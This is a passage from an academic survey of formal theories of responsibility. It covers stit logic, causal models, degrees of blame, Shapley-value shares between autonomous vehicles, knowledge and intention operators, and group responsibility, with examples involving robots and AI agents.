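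Streit also criticises Baltag, Canavotto and Smets for assigning too little responsibility when chance is involved, and the tilted table example supports this criticism. But Streit's own predicates can assign too much. Suppose a cat sometimes jumps onto the table and knocks things off. An agent tilts the table slightly and the vase stays put, but then the cat knocks it to the floor and it breaks. Because the tilt raised the chance that the vase would break, and it did break, the agent is responsible under both predicates, even though the tilt played no part in the breakage. We could describe the outcome more narrowly, as "the vase slides off and breaks", but then we have to know beforehand which causal route matters.

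### Causal models and degrees of responsibility

Structural causal models represent such routes directly. They consist of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. For the vase we might write:

breaks = (tilted and slippery) or cat

To find out what an act contributed, we change the value of its variable and recalculate. If the table was tilted but not slippery, and the cat jumped, the vase breaks whether or not we change "tilted", so the tilting was not a cause. The equations also have a direction, which solves the problem of the alarm. If the alarm depends on the tilting, switching the alarm off does not affect the vase. *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, a master's thesis, notes that few people have studied how causal models relate to stit, although each can represent parts of responsibility that the other handles badly.

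Causal models also allow responsibility to come in degrees. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the best-known measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Let k be the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's act. The agent's degree of responsibility is then 1/(k + 1). If a candidate wins a vote by 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one supporter's vote could change the result, so k is 5 and each has degree 1/6.

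If 50 kilograms of pollutant is enough to poison the river, each company has degree 1/2, because its waste would have made a difference only if the other had stopped dumping. If it takes 120 kilograms, each has degree 1. A degree measures how close an agent came to being decisive, not its share of the responsibility, so the degrees can add up to more than 1. In the close vote, the six supporters' degrees add up to 6.

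Such a model represents chance with variables that its equations do not explain, such as whether the table is slippery. If the table was slippery and there was no cat, the agent that tilted it has a degree of responsibility of 1. If we don't know, Chockler and Halpern average the degree over the situations that the agent considered possible, and call the result the degree of blame. An agent that gave a slippery table a probability of one in four, and had no reason to expect a cat, would have a degree of blame of 1/4.

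### Two vehicles and a slippery road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility into shares and attributes part of the outcome to the environment. In its example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in snow, and each can brake or not. Vehicle 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and vehicle 2 has a 0.6 chance. They crash if neither stops.

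Suppose neither vehicle brakes. For each group of vehicles, Mu and Najib calculate the chance of a crash if that group acts as it actually did and the other vehicles do their best to avoid a crash. If both vehicles do their best, the chance is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It is 0.6 if only vehicle 1 fails to brake, 0.2 if only vehicle 2 fails to brake, and 1 if neither brakes.

They then use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. We add the vehicles to the group one at a time, record how much each raises the chance of a crash, and average over the possible orders. Vehicle 1 raises the chance by 0.48 (from 0.12 to 0.6) if we add it first and by 0.8 (from 0.2 to 1) if we add it second, an average of 0.64. Vehicle 2 raises it by 0.08 if added first and by 0.4 if added second, an average of 0.24. Vehicle 1 gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to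 work. The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither vehicle, because it is the risk they could not have avoided.

The same formula gives results for the other combinations:

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Chance of a crash | Share of vehicle 1 | Share of vehicle 2 | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not brake | does not brake | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| does not brake | brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 |
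| brakes | does not brake | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

A vehicle that brakes has no share of the responsibility, even if it slides into the junction and the two collide. Mu and Najib also define a yes-or-no version of responsibility, based on the NESS test, which still requires the outcome to have been guaranteed. If only vehicle 1 brakes and they crash anyway, neither vehicle is responsible on that version, because a crash was not certain. The graded version still gives vehicle 2 a degree of responsibility of 0.08.

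These shares apply to the vehicles' strategies, not to a particular crash. When neither vehicle brakes, the snow has no effect on what happens. The vehicles still get a deduction of 0.12 because they might have crashed even if both had braked. The deduction measures how much of the risk was unavoidable, not how much the road contributed to the crash.

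## How do the agent's knowledge and intention change its responsibility?

If vehicle 1 failed to brake at the snowy junction because fog hid the other vehicle, its share of the responsibility would still be 0.64, the same as if it had detected the danger and driven on. Criminal law would treat these cases differently. According to Ramírez Abarca, American law treats an offence as most serious when the offender acts on purpose, and then, in decreasing order, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. For strict liability offences, the offender's state of mind makes no difference.

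Broersen used this ranking to divide responsibility into three categories. The first is causal responsibility, the only kind that basic stit logic can express. Informational responsibility also requires that the agent acted knowingly, so the logic needs an operator K_i for what agent i knows. Motivational responsibility requires that the agent acted knowingly and intentionally, so the logic needs a further operator I_i for what the agent intends.

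### Knowingly bringing something about

To represent what an agent doesn't know, we add to the model a record of which situations the agent cannot tell apart, where a situation is a moment together with a history. The agent knows φ if φ holds in all the situations that, for all it can tell, might be the actual one:

m/h ⊨ K_i φ if and only if m′/h′ ⊨ φ for every m′/h′ that i cannot distinguish from m/h.

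The other situations an agent considers possible may belong to different moments, because the agent can be unsure what has already happened. Agent i knowingly brings about φ if it knows that it brings about φ, written K_i E_i φ.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) takes an example from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly if the patient has eaten in the previous eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before arriving, but the chart is wrong. The doctor gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies.

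| | Doctor gives the anaesthetic | Doctor withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has not eaten | ready for surgery | not ready |
| Patient has eaten | dies | not ready |

Suppose a doctor gives an anaesthetic to a patient who has eaten, and this guarantees the patient's death. The doctor brought about the death, because it was avoidable by withholding the anaesthetic. But the doctor could not distinguish this situation from one in which the patient had not eaten and the anaesthetic would do no harm, so the doctor did not *knowingly* bring about the death. This ignorance excuses the doctor only for the death, since the doctor did knowingly give the anaesthetic.

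Whether an act is excusable can depend on what the agent has learned. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes a case in which Luther has to defuse a bomb by cutting a wire. The red wire is the right one only if a colleague has activated the bomb's fail-safe. The colleague has failed to do so, Luther cuts the red wire, and the bomb explodes. In one version, Luther has no way of knowing about the failure. In another, he has found out about it and secretly works for the terrorists. He brings about the explosion in both versions, but does so knowingly only in the second.

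Whether an agent acted knowingly depends on what it knew at the moment of choice, which game theorists call *ex interim* knowledge. This includes which option the agent is choosing, but not what others are choosing at the same moment. What a doctor learns after a patient's death is *ex post* knowledge and doesn't affect whether the doctor acted knowingly.

In their work on duties, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add the axiom K_i φ → [i]φ, which means that an agent knows only what its own choice guarantees. This makes the logic simpler but excludes some ordinary knowledge. Suppose someone tells cyclist a that cyclist b is about to swerve left. If b could still swerve right, a cannot ensure that b swerves left, so by the axiom a cannot know it either. We therefore cannot use the logic to hold a responsible for ignoring the warning, at least if the warning is meant to give knowledge.

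### What the agent ought to have done

An agent's ignorance also affects what we can expect of it. In Horty's theory of duty, each history has a value, and an agent ought to ensure whatever all its best available choices would guarantee. Horty later devised three puzzles to show that adding a knowledge operator to this theory is not enough to account for ignorance.

In one example, agent b puts a coin on a table and hides it from agent a. Agent a can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and not betting wins €5. Whichever side the coin shows, a's best choice is to bet on that side. So a ought to bet, and a knows this without seeing the coin, even though betting means giving up a certain €5 for a gamble.

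*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) solves the puzzle by distinguishing two kinds of duty. An objective duty depends on the facts, as in Horty's theory. For a subjective duty, one choice beats another only if it is at least as good in every situation the agent cannot rule out, and better in at least one. Betting on heads wins €10 or nothing, while not betting gives €5 in both cases, so neither choice beats the other and agent a has no subjective duty to bet.

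The other two puzzles change only the payment for not betting. If the coin in fact shows heads, a's duties are these:

| Payment for not betting | Objective duty | Subjective duty |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | bet on heads | none |
| €10 | do not bet on tails | do not bet |
| nothing | bet on heads | bet, on either side |

When not betting also wins €10, agent a has no objective duty to avoid betting, because betting on heads would be just as good. But a has a subjective duty not to bet, because it cannot see the coin and not betting is the only choice certain to win the full amount. When not betting wins nothing, a has an objective duty to win but doesn't know how. An agent can always knowingly fulfil its subjective duties, but not always its objective ones.

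In the anaesthetic case, the doctor objectively ought to withhold the anaesthetic, because the patient has eaten. The doctor has no subjective duty either way, since giving it is better if the patient has not eaten and worse otherwise. This conclusion seems too weak, because the chart gave the doctor a good reason to go ahead. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore define a third kind of duty, which requires the choice with the highest expected value according to the agent's beliefs. They assign a value of 1 to a patient ready for surgery, 0 to withholding the anaesthetic and −1 to death. If the doctor believes with probability p that the patient has not eaten, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. So the doctor ought, in this third sense, to give it whenever p is more than a half.

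No hospital would accept that rule, but the problem is the values assigned to the outcomes. If death counted as −99, p would have to be more than 0.99. A more serious problem is that the duty depends on whatever the agent believes. A doctor who assumed that the patient had not eaten, without opening the chart, would have the same duty to give the anaesthetic.

### Attempts and risks

In Broersen's sense, an agent attempts φ if it makes a choice that it believes gives φ the best available chance, and some other choice would give φ a worse chance. This definition matches the second of the seven criteria for moral responsibility, except that it uses the agent's actual beliefs rather than those the agent would be justified in holding.

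Suppose an agent lifting its end of a table thought that a quick lift had a 0.4 chance of making the vase fall and a gentle lift a 0.3 chance. Suppose it could also have left the table alone, with no chance of a fall. A quick lift is then an attempt to make the vase fall, even if somebody steadies the vase and the attempt fails, because the definition of an attempt concerns only the agent's choice.

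An agent can be careless about a harm without attempting it. An agent that lifts the table gently takes a 0.3 risk that the vase will fall. The agent is not attempting to make the vase fall, because a quick lift would have been more likely to do that. It is also not attempting to keep the vase safe, because leaving the table alone would have been safer.

In law, an agent is reckless if it takes such a risk knowingly, and negligent if it is unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. If a robot doesn't check whether anyone is near the table, it may estimate the chance of a fall at 0.01. Under Broersen's operators, the robot then counts as taking only a tiny risk. To capture negligence, Ramírez Abarca proposes asking whether a "reasonable agent" in the same position would have known that the act would lead to the harm. The model must then include the reasonable agent's knowledge.

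Broersen's definition also counts too many actions as attempts. A robot that lifts the table quickly because it is in a hurry counts as attempting to make the vase fall. The definition implies that an agent attempts whatever it brings about, so a robot that opens a door in winter attempts to let the heat out. Broersen warns that we cannot deduce an agent's aim from how likely its choice makes an outcome, so an attempt in this sense is not the same as an intention.

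### Combining knowledge, intention and duty

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) combines all these elements in one system. To represent intentions, the model assigns each agent a collection of sets of situations. Agent i intends φ, written I_i φ, if φ holds throughout at least one nonempty set in its collection. Any two of these nonempty sets must overlap, so an agent cannot intend both φ and ¬φ.

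The three categories of responsibility then have these definitions:

| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Informational | K_i[i]φ ∧ ◇K_i[i]¬φ | φ ∧ K_i¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇K_i[i]¬φ |
| Motivational | K_i[i]φ ∧ I_i[i]φ ∧ ◇K_i[i]¬φ | φ ∧ K_i¬[i]¬φ ∧ I_i¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇K_i[i]¬φ |

An agent has active informational responsibility for φ only if it knew that it was ensuring φ and had a choice by which it would knowingly have prevented φ.

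Active causal responsibility is stricter here than E_i φ, because it requires that the agent could have guaranteed that φ failed, not just that φ might have failed. Ramírez Abarca calls this policy lenient on blameworthy agents. In the case where 50 kilograms of pollutant was enough to kill the fish, each company brought about the fish's death but neither could have prevented it, so neither is responsible in any category under these definitions. But the policy simplifies the system, since active responsibility now always implies passive responsibility. Ramírez Abarca notes that anyone who finds it too lenient can use weaker conditions.

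How much blame an agent deserves depends on the category and on the agent's duties. Suppose a driver approaches a crossing where a traffic officer is holding up a stop sign for some children. The driver has both an objective and a subjective duty to stop. Let s mean that the car stops, and consider two ways the driver might fail to stop.

In one case, a terrorist has hacked the car and swapped the functions of the pedals, so the car speeds up when the driver presses the brake. The driver's choice ensures that the car does not stop, so [i]¬s is true. Using the handbrake would have stopped it. But the driver does not know that the pedal will have this effect, so K_i[i]¬s is false. The driver is only causally responsible, and the degree of blame is low.

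In the other case, a terrorist in the car threatens to shoot the driver's family if the car stops. The driver knowingly keeps going and could knowingly have stopped, so K_i[i]¬s and ◇K_i[i]s are both true. Ramírez Abarca holds that the driver did not intend to keep going, which makes I_i[i]¬s false. The driver is causally and informationally responsible, with a middle degree of blame. The degree would be high if the driver had also intended to keep going.

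But the system's axioms undermine the second verdict. Under them, an agent intends whatever it knew beforehand would hold no matter what anyone did, and it intends whatever follows from its intentions taken together. Suppose the driver intends the family to survive, and knows beforehand that they will survive only if the car keeps going. The driver then intends to keep going, so the degree of blame is high. To avoid this, we would have to leave the driver's wish to save the family out of the model, even though that wish is the driver's whole excuse. The operator I_i does not distinguish what an agent wants from what the agent knows must come with it.

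Blame also depends on the kind of duty the agent had. It is greatest if the agent had both an objective and a subjective duty, less if it had only a subjective duty, and less again if it had only an objective one. If the agent had neither, and no duty to do the opposite, it is not to blame. For example, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Blocking the shaft they are in against a flood saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. As with the coin when not betting wins €5, the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft but have no subjective duty to do so. If they block neither and one miner dies, they deserve less blame than if they had also had a subjective duty. The doctor likewise had only an objective duty to prevent the death. Because the doctor brought it about unknowingly, the degree of blame is low even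 for a breach of that weaker duty.

An earlier version, in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022), did not require knowledge for motivational responsibility. This makes a difference if someone puts an unlabelled powder in a drink, hoping that it is poison, and it is. The poisoner intends the death and brings it about, but does not know that the powder will kill. The poisoner is motivationally responsible in the earlier version but not in the later one, which puts the poisoner in the same position as a cook who mistook the powder for sugar. The earlier version seems better here.

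### What an AI agent might know and intend

Ramírez Abarca treats programs and robots as agents, but assumes that mental states accompany their actions. We first have to decide what in an AI agent counts as knowledge or intention.

Knowledge is easier to attribute to an AI agent than intention. In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern and colleagues say that a component of a computer system knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation in which the component has the same internal state. This definition doesn't require the component to have a mind, and it fits the operator K_i. If a dosing program reads the same wrong chart as the doctor, its internal state is the same whether or not the patient has eaten, so it does not knowingly bring about the patient's death.

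This definition can attribute too much knowledge to a machine, because it implies that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If the program's memory contains the time of the patient's last meal and a table of drug warnings, the program counts as knowing that the dose is deadly, even if it never compares the two. The definition also excuses machines that detect too little, since a robot with no sensor for people never knowingly runs anyone over. As with cyclist b's program, we should then ask what people knew when they chose to build or use the robot without a sensor.

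In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention based on an agent's reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent acts to produce an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. They use this idea to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning systems and language models from their behaviour. Suppose a robot tilts a table and the vase on it breaks. We repeat the situation, but let the robot detect that the vase will break whatever it does. If it now leaves the table alone, breaking the vase was probably its reason for tilting. If it still tilts the table, perhaps to reach a screw underneath, the breakage was probably a side effect. Neither Broersen's attempts nor the operator I_i could distinguish intended outcomes from side effects in this way.

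To apply the test, we need to know both what the robot did and how it would have behaved in a different situation. The test also assumes that the robot can take in the new information. A robot with a fixed routine would tilt the table either way, so by this test, it would not have intended to break the vase, even if a designer had chosen the routine to break it. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents has the same limitation.

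In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions the way people do. If liability depended on intention, those who use such programs might escape it, so Ayres and Balkin propose judging the people and companies behind the programs by objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care.

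Ramírez Abarca's system can represent an agent without aims of its own by giving it no intentions beyond what it knows to be unavoidable. Such an agent can never be motivationally responsible, because that requires intending an outcome it could knowingly have prevented. Its degree of blame is therefore never higher than middle, even when a person who did the same thing on purpose would deserve a high degree. Negligence and strict liability do not have this problem, because neither depends on what the agent intended.

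## When is a group responsible for something no member brought about?

All the definitions so far apply to one agent at a time. When several agents act at once, harm can come from a combination of choices, none of which would have guaranteed it alone. Stit logic deals with this by replacing the single agent with a group.

A group is any set J of agents. Its choice on a history h is the intersection of its members' choices, which means the set of histories that remain open if every member acts as it does on h. The group ensures φ, written [J]φ, when φ holds on all of them:

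m/h ⊨ [J]φ if and only if m/h′ ⊨ φ for every h′ that belongs to Choice_i(h) for every i in J.

The group brings about φ, written E_J φ, if in addition φ was not settled. Herzig and Schwarzentruber also allow a group with no members, which excludes no histories and so ensures exactly what is settled. Sergot points out that, apart from independence, groups follow the same laws as distributed knowledge, which is what several people would know if they pooled their information. Similarly, a group excludes every history that any of its members excludes.

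### Two vans at a junction

Two self-driving vans, a and b, reach a junction at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and they crash if and only if both go. On h1 both go, on h2 only a goes, on h3 only b goes, and on h4 both wait.

Suppose h1 happens. Van a's choice is {h1, h2} and van b's is {h1, h3}. There is no crash on h2 or h3, so neither van ensured the crash. The pair's choice is the intersection of these sets, {h1}, and there is a crash on h1, so the pair did ensure it. Since the crash was not settled, the pair brought it about, although neither van did.

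The vans chose freely, in the sense that each could go or wait whatever the other did. Given this independence, Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove a law about groups that influence each other:

[J][K]φ ↔ [J ∩ K]φ

Group J ensures that group K ensures φ exactly when the members they share ensure φ by themselves. For example, if a purchasing team and a safety team share one robot, the purchasing team can ensure that the safety team ensures a shutdown only if that robot's choice guarantees the shutdown.

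### What nobody brought about

Now suppose the vans move slowly enough to stop in time even if both go, unless there is ice on the road, and nobody controls the ice. History h1 then splits in two, one with ice and a crash and one with neither. If the vans crash, even their combined choice did not guarantee it, because that choice also contains the history without ice. Writing Ag for the set of all agents, we can express this as:

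φ ∧ ¬[Ag]φ

In this logic, φ merely happened if it occurred although all the agents together, Ag, did not ensure it. Checking Ag is enough because adding members to a group can only remove histories from its choice, so if any group had ensured φ, Ag would have ensured it too. With ten agents, this one check replaces 1,023, one for each nonempty group. To cover settled facts as well, we can use φ ∧ ¬E_Ag φ, which means that φ is true and no agent or group brought it about.

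It doesn't follow that the agents could do nothing about it. The vans could not have prevented the ice, but they could have prevented the crash, since there is no crash on any history where one of them waits. The formula ◇[Ag]¬φ separates the two cases, because it is true of the crash and false of the ice. The crash also passes the chance test applied to the pair. By both going, the vans brought it about that a crash was possible. So "merely happened" is a poor excuse for the crash, though a good one for the ice. (As in the case of the vase and the rain, all this requires leaving nature out of Ag.)

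### Removing the bystanders

The rule that a group ensures whatever its subgroups ensure is convenient for finding accidents, but it makes it hard to identify who is responsible. Suppose a third van, c, is parked round the corner, where it can only switch its lights on or off. When a and b crash, the group {a, b, c} also ensures the crash and brings it about. In a fleet of twenty vans, every group that contains a and b would bring about this crash, and there are 262,144 such groups.

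Sergot devotes the last part of his 2008 report to this problem. In his example, a lifts its end of a table, b does not lift the other end, and the vase on the table falls, as it always does in this version when the table tilts. A third agent, c, cannot affect the table or the vase. It seems right to say that a and b together made the vase fall and that c had nothing to do with it. Agent b is included even though it stood still, because the table would have stayed level if b had also lifted.

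The earlier definition of sole agency fails when applied to groups. It would require that the acts of those outside the group were not enough by themselves to bring about the event. If {a, b} meets this requirement, then so does {a, b, c}, whatever c did, because even fewer agents are left outside.

The obvious repair is to require a minimal group, one that brings about φ and contains no smaller group that does. Sergot writes this Δ_J φ. This requirement excludes {a, b, c}, because a and b still ensure the fall without c. To test whether a group is minimal, we only need to leave out one member at a time. For a single agent, Δ is the same as "brings about".

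An outcome can have several minimal groups. Suppose three robots push against a spring-loaded door, and any two of them are strong enough to keep it shut. Each pair is a minimal group, but the three together are not. Following Belnap and Perloff, Sergot calls an agent a contributor if it belongs to at least one minimal group, and a mere bystander otherwise, so all three robots are contributors.

He illustrates this with a bomb that goes off if an officer and one of that officer's technicians press their buttons together. Officer a's technicians are c and d, and officer b's only technician is c. The third column lists the smallest groups whose acts were needed, meaning that everyone else's acts alone would not have guaranteed the explosion.

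| Who presses | Smallest groups that ensured the explosion | Smallest groups whose acts were needed | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | a and c; a and d; b and c | a and b; a and c; c and d | all four |
| all but d | a and c; b and c | c alone; a and b | all but d |
| all but c | a and d | a alone; d alone | a and d |

In the last row, officer b pressed a button but is still a bystander, because b's only technician did not press. Sergot proves that the second and third columns always contain the same agents overall, so the list of contributors is the same whether we ask whose acts were enough or whose acts were needed.

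Agents that did nothing can still contribute to a result. Sergot counts both those who voted to leave and those who abstained as contributors to the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. For a smaller example, suppose five agents can vote on a proposal, which passes if more vote for it than against. Two vote for it, one votes against and two abstain. The two votes in favour do not guarantee that the proposal passes, since the other three agents could all have voted against it. Those two votes and the two abstentions together do guarantee it, and no smaller group does. The abstainers therefore contributed to the result, and only the agent who voted against is a bystander.

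Sergot compares six conditions in all. The table applies them to the vans, with c parked nearby, and to the robots at the door.

| Condition on group J | Vans a and b crash | Three robots push, two are enough | Four robots push, two are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: J ensures the outcome, which was not settled | {a, b}, {a, b, c} | every group of two or more | every group of two or more |
| E⁺: also, the others' acts were not enough | {a, b}, {a, b, c} | every group of two or more | every group of three or more |
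| Δ⁻: J ensures it, and had any one member acted differently it might have failed | {a, b}, {a, b, c} | every group of two or more | every group of two or more |
| Δ: no smaller group within J ensures it | {a, b} | each pair | each pair |
| Δ⁺: as Δ, and the others' acts were not enough | {a, b} | each pair | none |
| Γ: J ensures it, and each member was needed, given what everyone else did | {a, b} | none | none |

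Condition Δ⁻ includes the parked van again because it does not hold the other agents' acts fixed. If c had switched its lights on, a and b might also have waited. Sergot finds Δ⁺ odd because a fourth robot at the door should not remove every pair's responsibility. He considers only Δ and Γ worth keeping. An advantage of Γ is that at most one group can meet it. But Δ seems better for attributing harm, because under Γ a group could escape responsibility by recruiting one more helper than it needs.

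### From the group to its members

We can know that vans a and b together brought about the crash without knowing whether either is responsible for it. On the stricter reading of "could have prevented", each van is passively responsible, because it could have ruled out a crash by waiting, whatever the other van did. The two cyclists who crashed also form a minimal group, but neither is responsible on that reading.

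In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call a situation diffusion of responsibility when more than one agent is responsible, as with the vans, and a responsibility gap when no agent is, as with the cyclists. They regard both as faults in a procedure. Diffusion is a fault because it lets each party blame the others or leave it to them to act.

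Diffusion is less clearly a fault in an attribution. Van b's responsibility does not reduce van a's, because a could have prevented the crash just as easily whether or not b could have too. The harm that Jiang and Naumov describe comes from how people behave when they expect to share the blame.

In some collisions between two vehicles, neither driver is at fault. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car. In Jiang and Naumov's model, the vehicles collide if the uncle brakes and don't if he continues, whatever the lorry driver does. Only the uncle is responsible in this model, which is strange, because he was trying to obey the law. The model begins too late, after the lorry was too close to stop. If it began when the lorry driver chose how closely to follow, that driver could also have prevented the collision.

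A gap sometimes disappears if the agents act in turn and see each other's moves. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles are a dance team, and each has a red, a white and a blue costume. The team is disqualified unless Ann's costume matches Bob's or Charles's. All three wear different colours.

| Order of choosing | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
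| All at once | nobody | gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | diffusion |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles | diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | one agent responsible |

When Ann and the two men choose at the same time, nobody can be sure of matching anyone. If Ann chooses first, either man can copy her, so both men are responsible. If she chooses last, only she can guarantee a match, because the men cannot stop her from picking a colour that neither of them wears.

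The same method works for the cyclists. If b sees which way a swerves, b can always avoid the crash, so b alone is responsible if they crash. The method does not work for the vans, because an agent that can rule out the crash when both act at once can still do so when they act in turn. A change of order therefore never removes diffusion.

It also doesn't remove every gap. If the clemency board and the governor both refuse, neither could have guaranteed clemency, whichever decides first. But each refusal guaranteed that clemency would be denied, so both are actively responsible if they decide at the same time. The gap exists only if we require passive responsibility. The cyclists' gap is harder to close, because when they swerve at the same moment, neither is actively responsible either.

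Jiang and Naumov also report an earlier result by Naumov and Tao on procedures with several steps. If everyone knows the earlier moves, such a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path through it includes a step at which one agent can guarantee either result. The second cyclist is in this position. When Jiang and Naumov ask only who is responsible for breaking a given rule, they find many less trivial procedures with neither gaps nor diffusion. There is also no gap at the junction, even without a dictator, if a crash is the only outcome we care about, because either van could rule out a crash but neither could force one.

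### Votes that leave a gap

Voting can produce a responsibility gap even when every voter opposes the result. Suppose three reviewing programs decide whether a hospital should install a software update. They vote on three questions, and the hospital installs the update if a majority answers yes to all three.

| | Is it secure? | Is it compatible? | Is it well tested? | Should it be installed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
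| Program 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Program 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes, by the rule |

The hospital installs the update, which disables the patient monitors. The three programs together brought about the installation, and no smaller group did. No single program could have guaranteed blocking it, because the other two could have answered yes to everything. On the stricter reading, then, no single program is responsible, which leaves a gap. On the looser reading, which holds the other votes fixed, each program is responsible because it could have stopped the installation by changing one yes to a no.

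Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit used it to argue that a group can be responsible for a decision even when none of its members is. In a 2009 draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees objected that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. On their account, every program is responsible, because it contributed to the installation and could have made its contribution less likely by answering no throughout. But doing so would have required it to report faults it had not found, so it may be unfair to count this as a reasonable alternative.

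Giving each program a veto would close the gap but create diffusion, because each of the three could have blocked any harmful update. It would also create a new gap if the hospital needed the update and two programs vetoed it. Neither could have guaranteed the installation, just as neither the board nor the governor could guarantee clemency.

Gaps can also occur on Braham and van Hees's own account. *Voids or Fragmentation* describes two friends who agreed to meet but forgot to say where. Grand Central Station and Café Central are equally likely, and one friend goes to each. Both contributed to their failure to meet, but neither had an option that was less likely to contribute to it. Nobody is responsible for the failure, though each is responsible for having gone where they did. Had they agreed on the station, the friend who went to the café would be responsible for the failure. A rule of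 the road would likewise close the gap for the cyclists, so whoever deploys a fleet of robots has a good reason to settle such conventions in advance.

Members can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome. In another of Braham and van Hees's examples, a hiring committee splits its votes equally between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, because that vote helped to produce the tie that led to Ben's appointment, and a vote for Charlie would have made a social choice theorist less likely to be appointed. This member is not responsible for the appointment of a man, since voting for Alice was the best way to avoid that. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a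 man, but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. They prove that procedures in a large class can exclude gaps only by allowing fragmentation or by letting one agent force any outcome it likes. The theorem's requirement is demanding, because somebody must be responsible for every feature of every outcome, however trivial. Fragmentation seems the most acceptable of the three problems, because if one program is responsible for an update's being insecure and another for its being untested, an investigator knows what to ask of each.

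### Is any set of agents a group?

Many philosophers would object that two vans whose routes happen to cross are not a group, because they think agents form a group only if they share something such as a belief, a goal or an intention. Streit admits that treating groups as arbitrary collections of agents is "somewhat crude", and does not claim that collections are responsible in the full sense. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that a group can be responsible over and above its members, but only if it is an organised collective that qualifies as a moral agent itself. The two vans would not meet this condition, though a company might.

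If [J]φ is only a claim about what a combination of acts guaranteed, the objection is weak. The vans' choices together guaranteed the crash, whether or not the vans had anything in common or had agreed to act together. Sergot's conditions describe only this unwitting kind of agency. The objection matters when we blame the group or make it pay for the damage.

In Khaitovich's *Plan-restricted group STIT logic*, a set of agents acts as a group only on histories where its members have a joint plan, adopted by agreement, bargaining or public declaration, and none of them acts against it. If one member departs from the plan, the members act only as individuals. This restriction makes the logic decidable, whereas ordinary group STIT is undecidable with three or more agents.

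An inactive group has no histories in its choice, so [J]φ is true of it for every φ, even a contradiction. We therefore have to check that a group was active before concluding that it ensured something. A group can also escape responsibility by being inactive. If a team of robots has agreed to keep an exit clear and one of them blocks it, the team was not acting as a group at that moment, so we cannot hold it responsible as a group for the blocked exit.

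Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, looks instead at who helps whom. Troquard objects that in some earlier logics every larger group containing a responsible group is also responsible, while in the rest no larger group is. Neither rule fits a gang of robbers, where the whole gang, a part of it or several parts might be responsible.

This logic takes "brings about" from an older tradition that gives it a few axioms rather than defining it by histories. It adds an operator A_i φ, which means that i tries to bring about φ. Agent i successfully assists agent j to achieve φ when:

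E_i(A_j φ → φ) ∧ A_j φ

In words, j tries to bring about φ, and i brings it about that φ holds if j tries. In the *Peanuts* cartoons, for example, Lucy is supposed to hold a football while Charlie Brown kicks it. He certainly tries, but she usually pulls the ball away, so she does not bring it about that he kicks the ball if he tries. (In the strip of 16 November 1952, she fails by holding it too tightly.)

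A cohesion network for a group is a diagram with arrows from helpers to those they help. The helpers and the helped can be individuals or smaller groups within the group, and every member must appear somewhere. The group brings about φ if, in at least one network the model allows, every arrow stands for a successful act of assistance. When three people lift a piano that takes all three to lift, each helps the other two, so together they bring it about that the piano is lifted.

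The door with three robots shows how this avoids both extremes, if we count pushing as trying. Robot a helps b, b helps c, and c helps a, because any two can keep the door shut. All three therefore act as a group, though not a minimal one. A fourth robot that stands idle neither tries nor helps, so no arrow can start or end at it.

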